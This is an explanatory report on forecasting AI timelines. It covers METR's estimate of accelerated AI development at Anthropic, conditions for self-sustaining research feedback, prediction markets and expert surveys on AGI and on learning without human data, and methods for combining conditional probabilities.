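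The index measures who does the work, not how fast the models improve. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents at Anthropic began working more hours than its staff in March 2026, but spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people. If that share applied to a whole project, infinitely fast agents would shorten it by only 20%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* similarly describes human review of code as the main constraint now.

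METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026 to estimate the effect on progress itself. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development and said growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

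The estimate has several weaknesses. METR relied partly on Anthropic's benchmark index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Globaia reports that METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

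METR's figure is close to what Forethought expected at parity. Forethought assumes that people and AI systems would then together do ten times as much research, and that half of software progress depends on this work. Software would improve about 3.2 (√10) times as fast, and AI as a whole about twice as fast. Anthropic seems to have reached that pace while people still led most of the research. Either AI speeds up research earlier than Forethought assumed, or the benchmark scores overstate the gain.

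Evidence from other companies is thinner. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect real automation. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that current evidence is insufficient to forecast automation and comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

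### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A faster pace doesn't establish that each improvement will come sooner than the last, since developers have also been adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would keep speeding up even if those inputs stopped growing. It requires a strong enough loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which do more research, which produces better algorithms. Their condition is

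a × b × c > 1

where a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, b is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of model capability, and c is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

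They estimate that efficiency and research effort each tripled yearly, so a is 1. Based on Epoch AI's data, c is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if b exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that threshold, each extra ECI point makes research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. They assumed that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start of that period, and used a fourfold gain from a more recent survey of Anthropic's staff. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16), or about 9% per point. An average of 15% would have required a gain of more than ninefold. According to Diario Popular, some Anthropic employees suggested speed-ups as high as 12-fold in informal Slack polls in October, but those were the highest answers, and working faster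 on one's own tasks doesn't necessarily mean producing more research.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The table shows the threshold each one gives under the same formula, with research effort held at threefold growth.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per ECI point |
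|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 15% |
| 10-fold | The whole training process | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a 9% gain per point would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the real gain were twofold, each point would have added only 4.4%, which is below every threshold in the table. The evidence so far suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, though they expect the gain per point to keep rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

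A shortage of computing power could also weaken the loop. Some new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, and Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if runs stopped growing. That would halve a and double the threshold, to about 31%. Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent a software explosion, but attributes the slowdown to a lack of computing power, not data.

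Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, and Forethought accepts that a large part of it may. If much of that improvement came from people writing better exercises and demonstrations, past growth rates overstate what AI systems could achieve without human help.

### Turning a speed-up into a date

Faster research shortens only the part of a wait that depends on research. Collecting data, running long experiments and building chips take time regardless. If a milestone is T years away at the old pace, a share f of that time can't shrink, and research runs k times as fast, then

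new wait = T × (f + (1 − f) / k)

The table applies this to a milestone that would otherwise be ten years away. The first three speeds cover METR's range, and the last is hypothetical.

| Research speed | Everything speeds up | 40% of the wait can't shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 7.7 years | 8.6 years |
| 2 times | 5.0 years | 7.0 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 years | 6.0 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 4.6 years |

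A forecaster shouldn't apply this correction to a trend that already includes the faster progress of 2026, because that would count the speed-up twice. The calculation also assumes that k is constant. If the feedback becomes self-sustaining, k will keep growing, but the share of the wait that can't shrink will still set a minimum.

Automated research could readily help with growth without new human text. A program can measure whether a training method gets more out of the same text, so AI systems can try many methods with little supervision. A method that needed half as much text would double the effective stock, which is worth about eight months. Even at twice the pace, this milestone would come forward by two years at most, because text will probably run out between 2027 and 2030 anyway.

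The effect on training without human tasks or answers is harder to predict. AI systems that are good at research should also be good at writing environments and finding faults in them. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress may accelerate only in narrow capabilities, such as programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check. Training without human tasks or answers is a milestone that also requires improvement in fields such as law and medicine. Faster progress in checkable work alone might bring it forward very little, unless AI researchers found a better way to judge answers in the other fields.

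Automated research could in principle shorten the wait for learning from scratch the most, since that depends on a learning method nobody has found. However, a company that had such a method would have little reason to use it without human text. At four bytes per token, the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3 come to 144 terabytes, which fit on a handful of hard drives. A system trained without them would have to use computing power to rediscover what it could have read. In a software explosion, computing power is the scarcest input, so companies would be especially reluctant to use it this way.

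If human text turned out to limit what systems can discover, developers would have a reason to leave it out, but they could also start from text and switch to experience later. The developers with a reason to avoid text entirely are therefore mainly companies such as Ineffable Intelligence, for which learning without human data is a goal in itself. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately whether a method will exist and whether anyone will pay to use it on a large scale. If there is a 60% chance of a workable method by some date, and a 25% chance that somebody then trains a broad system with it in time, the chance of reaching the milestone by that date is 15%.

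## Turning surveys, markets and published forecasts into a date

Very few published forecasts address any of the three milestones directly. No expert survey seems to have asked when AI could learn without material made by people. Some small prediction markets and one company's forecast address a similar question. Much larger surveys ask about related events, mainly the arrival of AI that can do most human work.

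### Forecasts close to the milestones

Manifold's traders use play money to buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a share is their combined estimate of the event's probability. The price on *GPT-Zero*, the question closest to learning from scratch, was 16% in November 2024, when 18 people had traded. By July 2025, 22 people had traded and the price was 33%, but only about 250 units of play money had changed hands between those dates.

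A forecaster can turn such a price into a date by assuming that the event is equally likely to happen at any moment until it does. The probability that it happens within t years is then

p = 1 − e^(−ht)

where h is the yearly rate. A 33% chance over the four and a half years to the end of 2029 gives a rate of about 0.09. The probability reaches 50% after ln(2) / h years, or in spring 2033. The November price gives early 2045, so a handful of trades moved the date by twelve years.

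Traders have little reason to correct a price like this. Somebody who believed the true chance was 10% could bet against the event at a price of 67%, but would have to wait until 2030 for an expected gain of about 7% a year. The July price predates the founding of Ineffable Intelligence that November. The price is also hard to reconcile with doubts about whether anyone would pay to train such a system, because if there were only a 25% chance that someone would, the chance of the event could be at most 25%.

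Ineffable has published no results. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* (2026) gives February 2028 as the median date for its first public paper, demonstration or test result, with an 80% interval from February 2027 to June 2030. The forecast assumes new training environments take one or two years to mature, and the company's computing cluster started up only in June 2026. Silver also seems to prefer a single big reveal, like AlphaGo's, to regular updates. But a short technical note written to attract recruits would count as a result and could appear at any time.

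February 2028 is therefore the forecast date of a publication, which might fall far short of the milestone. FutureSearch gives a 33% chance that the first headline result will come from games or simulated environments, 18% that it will come from mathematics, and 23% that none will appear by the end of 2028. The company's median date for a frontier model, one that competes with the leading systems, is June 2035. That date is more relevant to learning from scratch, although a company that needed nine more years might have started using human text by then.

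Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects that within 5 to 20 years an AI will be able to learn new knowledge as well as a person, according to The Information. People learn much of what they know from other people, so such a system might still need some human-made material, though far less than today's models.

The markets on growth without new human text are even smaller. In January 2025, seven traders on Manifold gave a 75% chance that a competitive model would get over half its training data from a language model. A developer could do that while also adding human text. In another Manifold market, only four traders gave a 72% chance that a widely used model would train partly on data from a small algorithm by 2030.

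Traders on Manifold's *We are going to start running out of data* bet on the year when a shortage of training data begins. In October 2025 its nine traders put 44% on 2025 or earlier and 18% on 2026, which makes 2026 the median. These probabilities assume that a shortage happens, because Manifold will cancel the question if none does. Traders still had 18% on 2023 and 2024, which were already over, so they evidently disagreed about what counts as a shortage. Epoch AI's calculation from the size of the web is much better evidence.

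No market seems to ask about training without human tasks or answers. The closest was a question Manifold listed in 2025 on whether, before 2026, a developer would use more computing power to fine-tune a model than to pretrain it. Traders put the probability at 68%, but a developer could do this using only tasks written by people.

### What the large surveys asked

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, 15% of those contacted.

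In one question about the causes of past progress, respondents estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade if only half as much of some input had been available. The inputs included the effort put into making training datasets larger and more available. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. Training data came in between. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%.

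The answers suggest that researchers see data as one important input among several. But the answers can't show how AI would progress without human data, because the question is only about halving the effort and doesn't distinguish human-written from model-written text.

The survey also asked when 39 specific tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. One task, which comes close to learning from experience, requires a system to spend time in a virtual world and then write down the equations that govern it. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of being feasible within 12 years, or by about 2035. But a system that had already read every physics textbook could qualify, and discovering one world's equations is a much narrower ability than broad competence.

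Three more questions concerned an intelligence explosion, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives their wording. One asked 299 people about the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years if AI did nearly all research and development. 29% thought it was probably right, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it was probably wrong. Another 298 people estimated the chance that progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. Answers to these questions have hardly changed since 2016.

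A forecaster can't use that 20% directly to calculate how far automated research would shorten the wait, because the explosion Forethought describes starts when AI matches people at AI research alone. That could happen long before AI surpasses people at everything.

More recent opinions are scarcer. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% of them believed self-improving AI already existed and another 21% expected it within two years. Anthropic rated none of its own research as fully automated in August 2026, so many of the respondents probably had less than full automation in mind.

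### Dates for AI that can do most human work

The most widely quoted forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI Impacts asks survey respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls "high-level machine intelligence". In 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their date was 2116. These are nearly the same event, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording or order of the questions.

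Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a date or a probability. People who named the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% gave a combined answer of 17 years, while the answers of those who estimated the chance by particular years implied 34 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the questions on tasks and occupations and showing how widely individual answers differ.

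AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey, which took place in December 2024 but was published only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for every task had moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098. Only 10% of the people invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

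The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026. In the survey, a system counts as AGI if it is on sale to the public, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

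The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Quoting 2050 alone leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, which gives a date of about 2057.

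The panel's members also forecast what the panel will say, which is easy to confuse with a forecast of what will happen. After criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of an earlier question in *Introducing LEAP*. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to judge that progress by 2030 was rapid. This differs from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because a forecaster could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

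Other forecasts are earlier. The Information reports that Manifold's traders were evenly split on whether AGI would arrive before 2036. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. One reason it gives for a later date is that there is less training data from the most capable people. It calls the effect of AI on AI research one of its biggest uncertainties, and adds that even the AI Futures Project, which models this effect, has low confidence in its own results.

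| Forecast | Event | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Manifold traders | AGI | About 2036 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
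| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2098 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | The same | 2116 |

### Why an AGI date is not a from-scratch date

AGI could arrive long before any system learns from scratch, so an AGI date is not a latest date for learning from scratch. Every definition in the table allows developers to use unlimited human text, demonstrations and ratings, and the companies closest to AGI do use them. If one of these companies built AGI, the system might quickly invent a method for learning without human text, but nobody would have to use that method in a large training run.

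It isn't an earliest date either. Learning from scratch requires broad competence, which a system could have without outperforming the best tenth of professionals in every office job. *GPT-Zero* requires only that a system match GPT-4, which fell far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's standard. A company such as Ineffable could in principle reach GPT-4's level decades before AGI.

AGI is still relevant, because it would probably speed up the necessary research. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040, and gives learning from scratch a 15% chance by that year if AGI has arrived and 3% if it hasn't. The overall chance of learning from scratch by 2040 is then 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.03, or about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show how far wrong a forecaster could go by using the 40% as the chance of learning from scratch.

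### How accurate these forecasters have been

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests that began in 2021, in which scores on maths problems and exam questions rose much faster than predicted. The forecasts in a follow-up for 2023 were also too low, and AI experts' forecasts were less accurate than those of the other forecasters.

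The pattern has continued. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and would reach 33% only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of the 15 problems and earlier models had together solved three, so the miss was less dramatic than it looks.

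In the 2026 survey, experts predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

This record does not justify making every date earlier. The tests measured models that had learned from human text and often from human-written exercises, so they show that progress with human material was faster than expected, but no forecaster has a track record on learning from scratch. Forecasts about data have also been too early, as when Villalobos and colleagues predicted in 2022 that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024.

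Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) discusses a comparison in which Metaculus, a site that combines people's stated probabilities, did better than Manifold. Metaculus had many more forecasters, which could explain the difference. If the number of forecasters matters that much, a Manifold question with 22 traders deserves little weight.

### Combining evidence for one milestone

Since no published forecast covers training without human tasks or answers, a forecaster has to build one. A simple method is to list the conditions the milestone requires and estimate the probability of each by a stated year, assuming that the earlier conditions have been met. The chance of meeting all of them is the product

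P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

where the vertical bar means "given". The next table applies this to the end of 2030. Every probability in it is illustrative. The last column shows the result when only that row's probability changes.

| Condition | Probability | Plausible range | Result across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Models write varied tasks in many fields without human examples | 75% | 60–90% | 13–19% |
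| B. Automatic checks work in fields such as law, where no program can mark answers | 50% | 25–75% | 8–24% |
| C. The gains last through long training | 70% | 50–90% | 11–20% |
| D. A developer trains a model this way and lets outsiders test it | 60% | 40–80% | 11–21% |

The central estimate is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 16%. Condition B affects the result most, so a forecaster with limited time should look first for better evidence on automatic judges. Setting every condition to its lowest value gives 3%, and setting them all to their highest gives 49%, a range the forecaster should report alongside the central estimate.

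To get a date, the forecaster repeats the estimate for other years. These figures are also illustrative.

| By the end of | A | B | C | D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 4% |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 16% |
| 2035 | 90% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 43% |
| 2040 | 95% | 85% | 90% | 80% | 58% |

A straight line between the last two rows crosses 50% in early 2038. With different inputs, the same method could give 2031 or no date. The percentages in the last column must never fall from one year to the next, because a milestone reached by 2030 still counts in 2035.

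### Mistakes that distort the result

The conditions in such a chain are usually linked. Reliable checks would make lasting gains more likely, because R-Zero's models got worse partly through training on wrong answers. Suppose lasting gains (condition C) have a 70% chance with reliable checks and a 20% chance without them. If the chance of reliable checks is 50%, the overall chance of lasting gains is 45%. But the chain already assumes that the checks work, so the right figure for C is 70%. Using 45% would lower the chain's result from 16% to 10%.

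Counting the same evidence twice has the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that models can write good enough tasks, then reads a paper whose result is twice as likely if they can than if they can't. The odds rise from 3:7 to 6:7, or 46%. If the forecaster then reads a news article about the same paper and updates again, the odds reach 12:7, or 63%, without any new evidence. The overlap can be less obvious between papers. R-Diverse, for example, builds on R-Zero and tests similar models.

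Forecasts also share evidence. Astral Codex Ten bases its dates partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and many of the institute's experts have probably seen those measurements too. If both sources gave the same date, their agreement would support it less strongly than agreement between two estimates based on separate evidence.

Long chains of conditions also tend to give low probabilities. Ten conditions with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all being met, so a forecaster can make almost any milestone look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Some of those steps may not be necessary. For example, a system might learn medicine without a reliable automatic judge if it could compare its predictions with instrument readings from patients. If this route had a 10% chance of working by 2030 when the main one failed, the total probability would be 0.16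 + 0.84 × 0.10, or about 24%, up from 16% for the chain alone.
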